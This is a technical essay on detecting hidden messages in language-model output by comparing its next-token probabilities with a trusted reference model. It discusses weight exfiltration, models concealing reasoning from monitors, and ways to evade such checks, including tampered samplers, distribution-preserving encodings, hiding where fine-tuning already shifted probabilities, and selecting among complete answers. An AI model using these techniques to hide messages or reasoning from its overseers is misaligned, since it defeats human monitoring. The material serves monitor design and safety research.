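# Detecting steganography by comparing next-token distributions against a trusted reference model

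## What the monitor compares, and where a message can be hidden

Steganography hides a message inside something that appears to carry none, such as an image or an audio recording. Text from a large language model can also carry a hidden message, because the model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and a secret rule can determine which one appears. To check for this, a monitor can run a second, trusted model, called the reference model, over the same text and compare it with the suspect model step by step. The suspect model is the one whose output may carry the message, or the server that runs it.

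Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over a server and smuggles the model's weights out through its answers to ordinary users. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, consider a model that encodes steps of its reasoning in its choice of phrase and uses them later in the text, so that a person reading it misses them. Comparison with a reference model applies to both cases, but the monitor has to check different places.

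### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The text so far, prompt included, is the context. From the context the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Many servers also discard the least likely tokens at this step.

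For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, *tea*, *coffee*, *milk* and *juice*, might assign them logits of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0 after the context "At breakfast she drinks". At temperature 1, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. At temperature 1/2, the same logits would give *tea* a probability of about 73 percent. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, but the argument does not depend on vocabulary size.

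The sampler is the program that draws one token from these probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues describe two common designs. The inverse probability transform lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and takes the token whose segment contains that number. In the example, a number below 0.5 gives *tea*, and 0.8 gives *milk*. The Gumbel-max trick adds separate random noise to each token's log-probability and takes the token with the highest total. Over many draws, the two designs produce the same frequencies. Both get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, whose starting value, the seed, determines the entire sequence. The same probabilities and seed should therefore always give the same token, but small floating-point differences between runs sometimes change the result.

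### Sender, receiver, key and warden

In the textbook setting for steganography, Alice and Bob are prisoners who want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through a warden, who will lock them up separately if he notices secret messages. In Cachin's (1998) terms, Alice uses a secret key she shares with Bob to transform an unaltered message, the covertext, into a stegotext. The warden may know everything about the system except the key. This assumption makes Alice's task harder, but it is sensible because a scheme that relies on nobody knowing about it is not very safe.

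With a language model, the sender is the suspect model or its server, the warden is the monitor, and the receiver is whoever holds the key and can read the output. The receiver may be the same model a few hundred tokens later, as in Roger and Greenblatt's case. The cover distribution is the distribution of text that would appear without a hidden message, and the monitor uses the reference model to estimate it.

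*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors by access. A black-box auditor can only query a system and look at its outputs, a white-box auditor has the weights and activations, and a grey-box auditor has something in between, such as sampling probabilities. The grey-box monitor in a reference-model comparison sees the suspect's output probabilities or, if those are unavailable, its sampled tokens, though with tokens alone it would count as black-box in Casper and colleagues' terms. It does not see the suspect's internal activations or the key. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who holds serving logs, prompts and tool-call records but not the weights. Such logs also help the comparison, because the reference model has to run on the same context as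 the suspect.

### Three quantities in bits

Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave to the token that appeared. In the breakfast example *tea* has a surprisal of 1 bit, *coffee* 2 bits, and *milk* and *juice* 3 bits each. Entropy is the average surprisal when the tokens really do come from the reference distribution:

$$H = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

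Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. If the model gave *tea* a probability of 1, the entropy would be zero and that step could not carry any part of a message.

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same tokens. With $Q$ for the suspect's and $P$ for the reference's,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Osborne and Keller (2008) explain it in the usual way, as the number of extra bits needed to encode draws from one distribution with a code built for the other. Suppose the suspect gives all four drinks a probability of 1/4. A code built for that distribution needs 2 bits per token. A code built for the reference needs $(1+2+3+3)/4 = 2.25$ bits, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. Average surprisal under the reference rises by 0.5 bits, from 1.75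 to 2.25. A monitor that has only the tokens measures surprisal, not divergence.

The order of the arguments matters too. If the suspect puts all its probability on *milk*, then $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 3 bits, which is the surprisal of *milk* under the reference. The reverse divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite, because the reference allows tokens that the suspect has ruled out. Cachin (2000) based a formal definition of security on the same quantity in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*.

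### Hiding in the sampler

The simplest place for a secret rule is in the sampler, after the model has computed its logits. The logits are unchanged and still give *tea* 1/2, *coffee* 1/4 and so on, but the tampered sampler chooses the token using the key and the message instead of the random number from the seed. A monitor that compares the suspect's probabilities with the reference's finds a KL divergence of zero at every step, however long the message.

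The tokens may still reveal the rule. A crude rule that picked each of the four drinks equally often would raise the average surprisal to 2.25 bits, as above, and a monitor would detect this with enough samples. A careful rule picks *tea* half of the time, *coffee* a quarter of the time and so on, so that to anyone without the key the text has the same distribution as ordinary samples. This kind of encoding is called distribution-preserving, and the monitor can detect it only by checking the random numbers.

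Rinberg and colleagues consider this situation, which is fairly easy for the attacker. The model needs no special training, since the rule is ordinary code running on a compromised machine. They note that language-model steganography can hide almost as many bits in a response as the response has bits of entropy. In the breakfast example, that would be close to 1.75 bits for a single token.

### Hiding in the model

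The other possibility is that the sampler has not been tampered with, and the model itself works out which token the message requires and puts all its probability on that token. If the message requires *milk*, the suspect's probabilities become 0, 0, 1 and 0, and any sampler with any seed will return *milk*. "Simulating stego sampling" means that the model reproduces, inside its own computation, the choice a tampered sampler would have made, and the result appears in the logits.

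The tokens can still look as ordinary as before. If messages call for *milk* one time in eight, then *milk* appears one time in eight. A monitor with the full probabilities has a much better chance of detecting the message, because it can see that the suspect put nearly all its probability on one token at a step where the reference model spread its probability over several. Re-running the sampler on the suspect's own logits would find nothing wrong, because the sampler worked correctly. Rinberg and colleagues concede a related limit in a footnote, where they say their scheme guards against a malicious inference stack but not against a model that leaks its weights as intended behavior.

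The clearest evidence that a model can learn a secret sampling rule in its weights comes from watermarking, a close relative of steganography in which the hidden content is usually a single bit indicating that the text carries the mark. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish decoding-based watermarks, which act on the model's probabilities from outside, from weights-based ones, which the model produces under ordinary sampling. They trained Llama 2 7B to minimize the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and that of a watermarked teacher. One of the teacher's rules uses a key and the preceding tokens to select a single token deterministically, so the student's target at each step put all the probability on that token. Another adds a constant to the logits of a keyed quarter of the vocabulary. With *coffee* as the favored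 quarter and a constant of 2, one of the settings they used, the probability of *coffee* would rise from 25 percent to about 71 percent.

For every type of watermark tested, the student model learned the settings that distort the text more. The median p-value on its output fell below 0.0001, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. Subtler settings were harder to learn and took more samples. A watermark is very different from an arbitrary message, but the mechanism by which the student learned it is relevant here.

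In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models to leak a 32-bit secret from the prompt. Each bit of the secret determines which half of the vocabulary the next token may come from. If the permitted half held *tea* and *milk*, the four probabilities would become 4/5, 0, 1/5 and 0, a divergence of 0.68 bits from the reference. The victim runs the model with standard software and an unmodified sampler. The best fully fine-tuned model transmitted the whole secret 87 percent of the time when given new secrets in prompts from its training set, and 56 percent of the time when the prompts were also new.

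Roger and Greenblatt trained the behavior on a smaller scale by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo to open its answer with one of 18 stock introductions. Each introduction stood for a different election year, which the model had to infer from a user's biography. The introduction helped the model give the answer that matched the user's politics. A randomly chosen introduction did not help, so the benefit came from the encoding rather than the additional words. In two of the six training runs, the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

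All of these models were trained for the task, and there is less evidence that models can do it without such training. *NEST* (2026) reports that the models it tested could not sustain hidden reasoning on complex mathematics, though Claude Opus 4.5 reached 92 percent accuracy on a simplified counting task. For now, then, an attacker who controls the server would probably find it easier to tamper with the sampler than to have the model itself hide messages. Hiding by the model matters most when someone else trained it, or when training may have accidentally rewarded the behavior.

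Some schemes use serving code to alter the logits after the model produces them and before the sampler draws a token. The distortion is visible only if the monitor receives the logits after this change. An investigator therefore first needs to establish where in the software any suspect logits came from, and whether a tampered server could have substituted false ones.

### Early statements of the idea

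The comparison came up in a forum discussion well before anyone built a detector of this kind for language models. In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, A Ray (2022) argued that training could lead a model to hide useful information in its phrasing. Such training usually penalizes KL divergence from the original model. Ray expected this to push hidden information into the "null space" of language, the many ways of saying the same thing, where it would incur no penalty.

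A commenter objected that KL divergence penalizes even changes that preserve meaning. If the original model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack", and the new model always writes the first, the penalty is 1 bit. This seems plainly right, and Ray accepted that any change to the distribution changes the divergence. Ray then revised the claim to say that information will collect where the original model was already uncertain, since hiding it there adds the least to the penalty.

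The proposal came next in the same exchange, as a question: why not compare the new model's token predictions with the reference model's, and see whether they disagree on odd grammatical patterns or on words relevant to the problem? Ray replied that training changes a model's predictions about everything to some degree. The comparison will therefore always show some disagreement, and the hard part is telling whether it comes from better performance or from a hidden message.

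Meier and colleagues made a similar suggestion in a footnote three years later. They wrote that if the uncompromised weights are known, one could check the sampled words against the model's log-probabilities, but they saw no obvious reason to do so without a prior suspicion. I would not put much weight on that last point, because a check that runs on all traffic requires no suspicion, and Rinberg and colleagues point out that the same check also catches bugs in the serving software. Meier and colleagues' own annotators, who knew that one text in each side-by-side pair was compromised, also picked out the compromised text in 91 percent of pairs for one model and 86 percent for the other.

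Ray's objection is the more serious one, and how much it matters depends on the reference model. If the worry is a hijacked server, the monitor can use a clean copy of the weights the server is supposed to be running, so that without a hidden message the two distributions differ only by numerical noise. If the suspect model has had further training and the monitor has only the earlier version, the distributions may differ widely at every token even when there is no hidden message.

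The monitor therefore starts by choosing a reference and deciding how much disagreement should raise an alarm. If the suspect's probabilities are available, logit comparison then measures the distance between the two full distributions at each position. Next, a token-likelihood test checks whether the sampled tokens look like draws from the reference. Finally, seed replay re-runs the sampler with its recorded seed to see which token it should have chosen. This can expose a carefully designed sampling rule that passed both earlier tests.

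## How far a hidden message must move the logits

If the sampler follows the model's next-token probabilities and its random numbers are independent of the message, the model can hide a message only by changing those probabilities. On average, their KL divergence from the reference model's probabilities must be at least the number of bits the token carries about the message and key. The sampled tokens may still look completely ordinary.

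### The identity

Take a single step in a fixed context, such as "At breakfast she drinks". Let $h$ be the hidden input, meaning everything that affects the suspect's choice and that the monitor does not know. In practice this is the message and the key. Each value of $h$ occurs with some probability $w(h)$, and for each value the suspect has a next-token distribution $r_h$. The reference's distribution $p$ does not depend on $h$. A monitor without the key, watching tokens produced with many different messages and keys, sees draws from the average

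$$m = \sum_h w(h)\, r_h$$

The information that a token carries about the hidden input is the average divergence of $r_h$ from this mixture:

$$I = \sum_h w(h)\, D(r_h\,\|\,m)$$

This is the mutual information between the token and $h$, or the average number of bits by which the token reduces a reader's uncertainty about $h$. It is zero if the suspect behaves the same way for every message and key. The identity is

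$$\sum_h w(h)\, D(r_h\,\|\,p) = I + D(m\,\|\,p)$$

To prove it, split the log-ratio for each token $i$ in two:

$$\log_2\frac{r_h(i)}{p(i)} = \log_2\frac{r_h(i)}{m(i)} + \log_2\frac{m(i)}{p(i)}$$

We multiply each term by $w(h)\,r_h(i)$ and sum over tokens $i$ and hidden inputs $h$. The left side becomes the average divergence from the reference, and the log-ratio of $r_h$ to $m$ becomes $I$. The log-ratio of $m$ to $p$ does not depend on $h$, so its weights sum over $h$ to $m(i)$, and the term becomes $D(m\,\|\,p)$.

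The result is standard. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) lists it as the "golden formula", and *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) states it for any mixture and any reference under the name "compensation identity". The reference only has to give nonzero probability to every token the suspect might produce, since otherwise the divergence is infinite.

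A monitor that has the suspect's logits can compute $D(r_h\,\|\,p)$ at each step without access to $h$, because $r_h$ is the distribution it receives. The average over many steps therefore measures both terms on the right. A monitor that has only the tokens, and no key, can at most measure how $m$ differs from $p$.

A particular test may detect less than this maximum. Suppose that over many messages the suspect produces *tea* half of the time, *coffee* a quarter of the time, *milk* a quarter of the time and *juice* never. The average surprisal is 1.75 bits, the same as without a message, but $D(m\,\|\,p)$ is 0.25 bits. A test of average surprisal would miss this difference, but counting how often *milk* and *juice* appear would reveal it.

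*The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) notes that, by the same algebra, the gap between the two divergences is the same for every reference. If the monitor's reference is a poor match for the suspect, $D(r_h\,\|\,p)$, averaged over $h$, changes by the same amount as $D(m\,\|\,p)$, so $I$ does not change.

### When the model picks the token itself

If the model puts all its probability on the token the message requires, the divergence is that token's surprisal under the reference. When messages require the four drinks in the same proportions as the reference, the divergence averages 1.75 bits per token, which is the reference's entropy. The mixture $m$ then equals $p$, so the tokens alone give no evidence of a hidden message.

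A model might reduce the divergence by putting only 0.9 of its probability on the required token and spreading the remaining 0.1 over all four tokens in the reference's proportions. When the message requires *tea*, *tea* gets 0.95 and the other three share 0.05. Averaged over messages, the distribution is $0.9p + 0.1p = p$, so the tokens still give no evidence of a hidden message. The divergence is about 0.71 bits when the message requires *tea*, 1.50 for *coffee* and 2.33 for *milk* or *juice*, for an average of about 1.31 bits. But each token now carries only 1.31 bits of the message instead of 1.75, because some tokens come from the ordinary draw. As long as the mixture stays at $p$, the average divergence equals the information per token, so the model cannot lower one without lowering the other.

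When $m$ equals $p$, the information also cannot exceed the reference's entropy at that step, which is often small for real models. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L²·M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, collected about a million next-token distributions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as it wrote a story in the style of Shakespeare. At a temperature of 1.1, and with only the most likely tokens kept, up to a cumulative probability of 95 percent, the average entropy was about 1.15 bits. Only one token remained at about 40 percent of positions, and the other positions averaged about 1.93 bits. The figures would vary with the prompt and settings, but a monitor should expect the evidence to be concentrated in the steps where the reference allowed more than one token.

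Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, tested an example of the all-or-nothing case using images from Janus-Pro-7B, which generates images token by token, much as a language model generates text. For each of 30 prompts, they used two ordinary sources and one that hid an invented 20-digit credit card number. The images looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 that contained one. The hiding source gave its own token sequence a probability of 1, while the ordinary sources gave it a far lower probability. Kalai and colleagues' selection procedure, which favors outputs that several sources rate as similarly probable, never returned an image with a hidden number. They describe the experiment as a sanity check, and with 30 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of returning such an image extends to 12 percent.

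The hidden number was 67 bits, but the divergence over a whole image equaled the surprisal of that image, regardless of the number's length. This is because $h$ includes the key. If the key and the message together determine every token, the divergence equals the full surprisal of the text, even if the message is a single bit.

The experiment also depends on the hiding source reporting its probabilities truthfully. The source was code that chose tokens for an unmodified image model. If the code had reported the image model's ordinary probabilities, the comparison would have found zero divergence, even though the images would have been the same. This would have been a case of a suspect sampler rather than a suspect model.

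### Hiding one bit in two groups of tokens

Many schemes, including that of Meier and colleagues, use each message bit only to restrict the next token to one of two groups. If the permitted group has total probability $a$ under the reference, the restriction multiplies each permitted token's probability by $1/a$, so the divergence is $\log_2(1/a)$.

Suppose a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines which of two groups of tokens the model samples from, and the groups have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference model. Restricting the model to the likely group gives a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15 bits, and restricting it to the unlikely one gives 3.32 bits. The average is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is the hidden information. The other 0.74 bits arise because tokens from the unlikely group appear half of the time instead of a tenth of the time. Given enough tokens,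 a token-likelihood test could detect this without the key.

The drinks could instead be split into two groups of equal probability, with *tea* alone in one and the other three drinks in the other. Restricting the choice to either group makes the logits diverge from the reference by 1 bit. The two restricted distributions average to exactly the reference distribution, so the divergence measured from the tokens is 0. The receiver learns the same amount as before.

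How much the tokens reveal depends on how evenly the two groups split the probability. Meier and colleagues divided the vocabulary by whether a token's ID number is odd or even. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) divided it by the tokens' positions in the model's embedding space, its internal coordinates for tokens, with a threshold that put about 64,000 tokens in each group. But halving the vocabulary does not halve the probability. If a single token has a probability of 0.99 and the bit is random, the message rules out that token half of the time. On average, 3.33 bits are then visible in the logits, and 2.33 of those are also visible in the tokens.

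This may be why Meier and colleagues' annotators did so well. They reported occasional odd spellings and unusual capital letters, which tended to appear when the natural token was in the forbidden group. In the identity, $D(m\,\|\,p)$ measures the deviation they were noticing.

A more careful scheme chooses the groups by probability at each step. Gaure and colleagues looked for two groups of tokens with nearly equal total probabilities, and hid nothing at steps where there were none. If the totals differ by a small amount $\delta$, the tokens give about $\delta^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits of evidence per step used. With totals of 5/8 and 3/8, $\delta$ is 1/4, and the formula gives 0.045 bits against an exact value of 0.047. Halving the imbalance reduces the evidence to about a quarter. But fewer steps qualify under a stricter standard of balance, and Gaure and colleagues' bit rate fell dramatically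 as they tightened it. Their scheme worked in the sampler, so it would have left the logits unchanged whatever the balance.

The model can also favor one group without excluding the other. If two balanced groups would each have a probability of 0.5, and the model gives the required one 0.6, the divergence is only 0.029 bits. Each token also conveys only 0.029 bits of information, so a random 32-bit secret would need at least 1,100 tokens. Meier and colleagues' best model chose the right group for 99.2 percent of bits when given new secrets in familiar prompts. If a model gave the right group a probability of 0.992, and the groups were balanced, the divergence would be about 0.93 bits per token.

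### A cap on what a whole text can carry

The identity applies to whole texts as well as single tokens. KL divergence obeys a chain rule, as *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) recalls: the divergence between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, where each step takes the text so far as given. With $R_h$ for the suspect's distribution over whole texts, $P$ for the reference's and $M$ for the average of $R_h$ over hidden inputs,

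$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D(r_{h,t}\,\|\,p_t)\right] = I(h;\text{text}) + D(M\,\|\,P)$$

Since $D(M\,\|\,P)$ is never negative, the expected sum of the divergences is an upper limit on how much the text can reveal about the hidden input. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) gives this inequality and credits it to Csiszár and Körner.

Suppose a monitor establishes that a model's divergence from the reference averages 0.01 bits per token. A 500-token answer can then carry 5 bits on average, and sending a random 32-bit secret takes at least 3,200 tokens. Sending the uncompressed weights of a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 12.8 trillion tokens. This divergence might therefore be tolerable if the concern is stolen weights, but not if it is a leaked password.

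Looking at whole texts also shows why the model must do more than match the reference on average at each separate step. Meier and colleagues use secrets of four lowercase letters, encoded as 32 bits in ASCII. There are only $26^4$ such secrets, so each carries at most about 18.8 bits of information. Suppose that the two groups of tokens are balanced at every step, the encoding is perfect and the reference's answer does not depend on the secret. The logits then differ from the reference's by a total of 32 bits over 32 tokens. The secret accounts for 18.8 of these bits, and the remaining 13.2 must appear as a statistical difference in the tokens themselves.

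Most of the shift is easy to find. Every lowercase letter in ASCII begins with the bits 011, so three tokens in every eight come from the same groups whatever the secret is. When Westphal and colleagues reproduced this setup, they had the model repeat the 32 bits four times over 128 tokens. The repetitions add no information, so with balanced groups, a monitor that tried the odd-even rule could detect about 109 of the 128 bits in the tokens.

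A good key makes such patterns too hard to find, though it does not strictly remove them. Suppose a 100-bit message and a 256-bit key together determine 1,000 tokens at 1.75 bits each. The logits give a total of 1,750 bits, but the hidden input contains only 356, so by the identity at least 1,394 bits must be in $D(M\,\|\,P)$. A monitor with unlimited computing power could find them in the tokens by trying every key, but no real monitor can do that. Kalai and colleagues make the same distinction for their hidden card numbers. The images' distribution is exactly unchanged if the secret randomness is ideal, but with a real pseudorandom key it is only computationally indistinguishable from the original.

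The cap applies to an average, so it allows rare large leaks. If 99 answers in 100 match the reference exactly and the other one diverges by 500 bits, the average is only 5 bits. A monitor should therefore keep a running sum of the divergence for each text as well as an overall mean.

Kalai and colleagues prove a stricter version. If the suspect never makes any output more than $R$ times as likely as the reference does, the output carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits about the message. The "+1" is there because their procedure sometimes returns nothing, which can also convey information. If it always returned an output, the identity would give $\log_2 R$ directly, since no log-ratio can be larger. In the breakfast example, a model that puts all its probability on *milk* makes it 8 times as likely, so the limit is 3 bits, compared with the 1.75 bits that the tokens carry on average. $R$ also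 limits the chance of producing an output that decodes to a particular secret. If ordinary outputs would decode to a given 20-bit secret about one time in a million, a suspect with an $R$ of 8 can raise this to at most about eight in a million.

### Where the cap stops holding

The proof assumed that $p$ does not depend on the hidden input, but it may if the secret is in the prompt and the reference reads the same prompt. For example, an honest model asked to summarize an email containing a password may repeat the password. If the reference is equally likely to do so, the divergence is zero even though the password has leaked. The comparison measures only what the suspect leaks beyond what the reference would.

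Kalai and colleagues point out that their limit on mutual information does not carry over directly when the reference's prompt also contains the secret. They instead limit "maximal leakage", which takes, for each possible output, the message that makes that output most likely. On this measure, the suspect leaks at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits more than the reference. The monitor could restore the original limit by removing the secret from the reference's prompt, but every honest use of the secret would then add to the divergence.

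Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, object that methods of this kind need a known reference distribution of message-free text, and that nobody can know this distribution for the reasoning of language models. They propose comparing how useful a text is to agents that can decode its hidden content and to agents that cannot.

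Like Ray's objection, this one is serious for anyone who wants to treat a high divergence as evidence of a message. It matters much less for the cap, because the inequality holds for any reference that does not depend on the hidden input. A badly matched reference makes the cap looser, but the cap still holds. If the summed divergence from a poor reference is 5 bits, the text still carries no more than 5 bits on average.

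If the model can predict the sampler's random numbers, it can steer the token with a tiny change to its logits. Suppose the sampler lays the probabilities end to end, and the next random number will be 0.5005. This falls just outside the segment for *tea*, which ends at 0.5, and would give *coffee*. A model that could predict the number could raise *tea* from 0.5 to 0.501 and get *tea*, with a divergence of about three millionths of a bit. Such near misses are rare, but they are enough to break the proof, which requires the random number to be independent of $h$. The monitor can prevent this by generating each random number only after the suspect model has committed to its logits.

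**Whether the text came from those logits**

Westphal and colleagues present a result that seems to contradict the cap. They divide the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, so that the choice of group conveys 10 bits, and calculate that this can require as little as about 0.038 bits of divergence per token. In their example, the reference gives its top token a probability of 0.5 and the required token 0.3. The suspect gives each about 0.4, so that the required token can become the top choice.

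The calculation assumes that the server always outputs the top token. If the server instead sampled randomly from the altered distribution, it would output the required token only about 40 percent of the time. The example also assumes that whenever the required token is not already the top token, it has a probability of 0.3, which cannot be true for 1,023 different groups. If the other 1,022 groups share the remaining probability of 0.2 equally, with one token each, the same formula gives an average of about 1.77 bits, more than forty times the published figure.

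Even so, 1.77 bits is much less than 10, and Westphal and colleagues are right that probabilities taken before a deterministic choice understate how much the text can carry. The monitor can correct for this by comparing the distributions the tokens are drawn from, after the temperature and any cut-off are applied. If a server always picks the top token, its distribution puts all the probability on that token. If the suspect's top token then differs from the reference's, the divergence is infinite, and the monitor only has to rule out near-ties and benign differences between the models.

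A sender can also hide a message without changing the logits, by choosing among finished answers. Someone who generates eight honest answers and sends the one that suits the message conveys up to 3 bits, though the logits match the reference at every step. Kalai and colleagues use the same fact in their proof. The most that untrusted sources can do to their procedure is equivalent to choosing one of $R$ honest samples or none, which conveys up to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits. The monitor therefore needs to see every answer the server generated, including the ones it discarded.

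The bound also doesn't cover text that an agent composes with tools and then copies into its answer, because the message arrives through the context instead of the logits. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) examines this setting.

### Which check detects which hiding place

If the sampler hides the message, the identity still applies to the tokens, with $r_h$ as the tampered sampler's output distribution, but it no longer applies to the logits. The table assumes that the monitor receives genuine logits and has a well-matched reference but no key.

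| Where the message is hidden | Logit comparison | Token-likelihood test | Seed replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model, honest sampler | $I + D(m\,\Vert\,p)$ on average | At most $D(m\,\Vert\,p)$, which may be zero | Nothing when run on the suspect's logits; mismatches when run on the reference's |
| Suspect sampler, honest model | Nothing | At most $D(m\,\Vert\,p)$, which may be zero | Tokens that the recorded seed would not have produced |

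## Choosing the reference model and setting the alarm level

Even if a suspect model isn't hiding messages, its next-token distributions will differ slightly from the reference's, and how much depends mainly on which reference the monitor uses. The closest match is a copy of the same weights on trusted hardware. If nobody has a trusted copy, or if training may have taught the model to hide messages, the monitor may have to use an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), the base model before fine-tuning, or a different model.

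### How far an honest suspect is from each reference

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured several of these differences on one scale. They were studying a way to train small models on their own answers, in which one program writes the answers and another recomputes the token probabilities. The two programs can produce different probabilities because of numerical noise, compressed weights or out-of-date weights. They report the KL divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

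The last column below uses the cap from the previous section to show the most hidden information a 500-token answer could carry, on average, if the monitor tolerated the divergence in that row. The Llama row is for a 3-billion-parameter model, and the others are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Honest difference | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different software | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.6 |
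| Weights up to eight versions old | 0.0028 | 0.0040 | 2 |
| Same weights, 8-bit serving (Llama) | about 0.01 | 0.014 | 7 |
| Before and after 100 or 200 training steps | 0.082 | 0.12 | 59 |
| Before and after reinforcement-learning fine-tuning | 0.0965 | 0.14 | 70 |
| Same weights, every layer compressed | 0.56–0.68 | 0.81–0.98 | 400–490 |

The difference between an honest model and the reference leaves room for less than one hidden bit per answer if the reference is an exact copy. If the reference is the same model before fine-tuning, there is room for about 70 bits, more than twice the 32-bit secret in Meier and colleagues' experiments.

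The two training rows are only a rough guide. Yu and colleagues measured them on text that the older model wrote, but a monitor would use text from the newer one, which would generally give a different figure. The training also covered only math problems, and a general-purpose fine-tune would probably move the probabilities further.

The last row shows that a copy of the weights is a poor reference if the server runs them in a different number format. Servers often compress weights, or the KV cache (stored intermediate results for earlier tokens), from 16 bits to 8 or fewer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the resulting divergence came from one layer's cache. Keeping that cache in 16 bits reduced the estimated divergence from 0.52 nats to 0.0037. The number of bits alone is a poor predictor of divergence, so the monitor should run the reference in the server's format and measure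 the remaining difference.

The reference model also has to receive the same prompt as the monitored model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compared five public services running Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy of the model. Two of the services that diverged more were using an older system prompt and an older chat template (the fixed text that surrounds a user's message), which Karvonen and colleagues think probably explains much of the divergence. Even with the right weights, a mismatched template could easily cause a monitor to report a hidden message where there is none.

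**The base model**

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) examines where in a text fine-tuning changes next-token probabilities. The team took answers to competition math problems from two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, both trained by reinforcement learning, and ran the base model over the same text. Divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for one version, DAPO, and at over 98 percent for the other, SimpleRL, whose training limited changes more strictly. The remaining changes were largest on average near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end.

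This helps a monitor, because a message spread evenly through a text would produce divergence at many positions where honest training usually produces none. But a model could hide its message at the positions that training would have changed anyway. A 500-token answer would have up to about 10 such positions for SimpleRL and 85 for DAPO. At the 1.93 bits per open position that Gaure and colleagues measured in Llama 2, these could carry roughly 19 and 164 bits, respectively.

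Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, makes the base model a worse reference. The Qwen Pilot Team found that many more positions changed strongly after supervised fine-tuning, with elevated divergence throughout the answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports consistently higher KL divergence from the original model after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Most chat models have had both kinds of training.

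A cruder measure compares token ranks instead of probabilities. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) takes the fine-tuned model's top token at each position and looks up its rank in the base model's predictions. A position counts as shifted if the token is outside the base model's top three. This is easy to compute and interpret, but it would miss a message encoded only by choosing among those three tokens.

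**A different model**

An unrelated model is the last resort. If it divides text into tokens differently, the two models' probabilities cover different vocabularies and can't be compared position by position, though the monitor can still compute the surprisal of the text as a whole. If the vocabularies match, the comparison is possible, but the cap will usually be too loose to be useful.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

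Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. BF16, the 16-bit format many models run in, keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the two 1s are added first, the computer then adds 2 to 256 and gets 258.

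Real systems keep many intermediate sums in a more precise format, so the errors are usually smaller than this. But *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that two programs can still give different outputs because only one of them rounds an intermediate result to BF16.

The order of addition depends on the server's load. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. Rinberg and colleagues call this the most common source of numerical noise. Mixture-of-experts models add another source because they send each token through only some parts of the network, and a tiny numerical change can alter which parts.

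The monitor also adds noise. The suspect generates a text one token at a time, but the monitor can score the finished text in a single pass, which Karvonen and colleagues report is three to five times faster in practice. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent but add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that even the top token sometimes changes between two programs running the same weights on the same text.

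**How large the noise is**

Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, used total variation to measure the noise for six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If *tea* falls from 50 to 49 percent and *coffee* rises from 25 to 26, the total variation is 1 percent.

The total variation between an H100 and an A6000 GPU averaged 0.84 to 1.38 percent per token, depending on the model. It was 0.86 to 1.42 percent between step-by-step generation and parallel scoring on the same GPU. Buying the same hardware as the server would therefore not help a monitor that scores texts in parallel.

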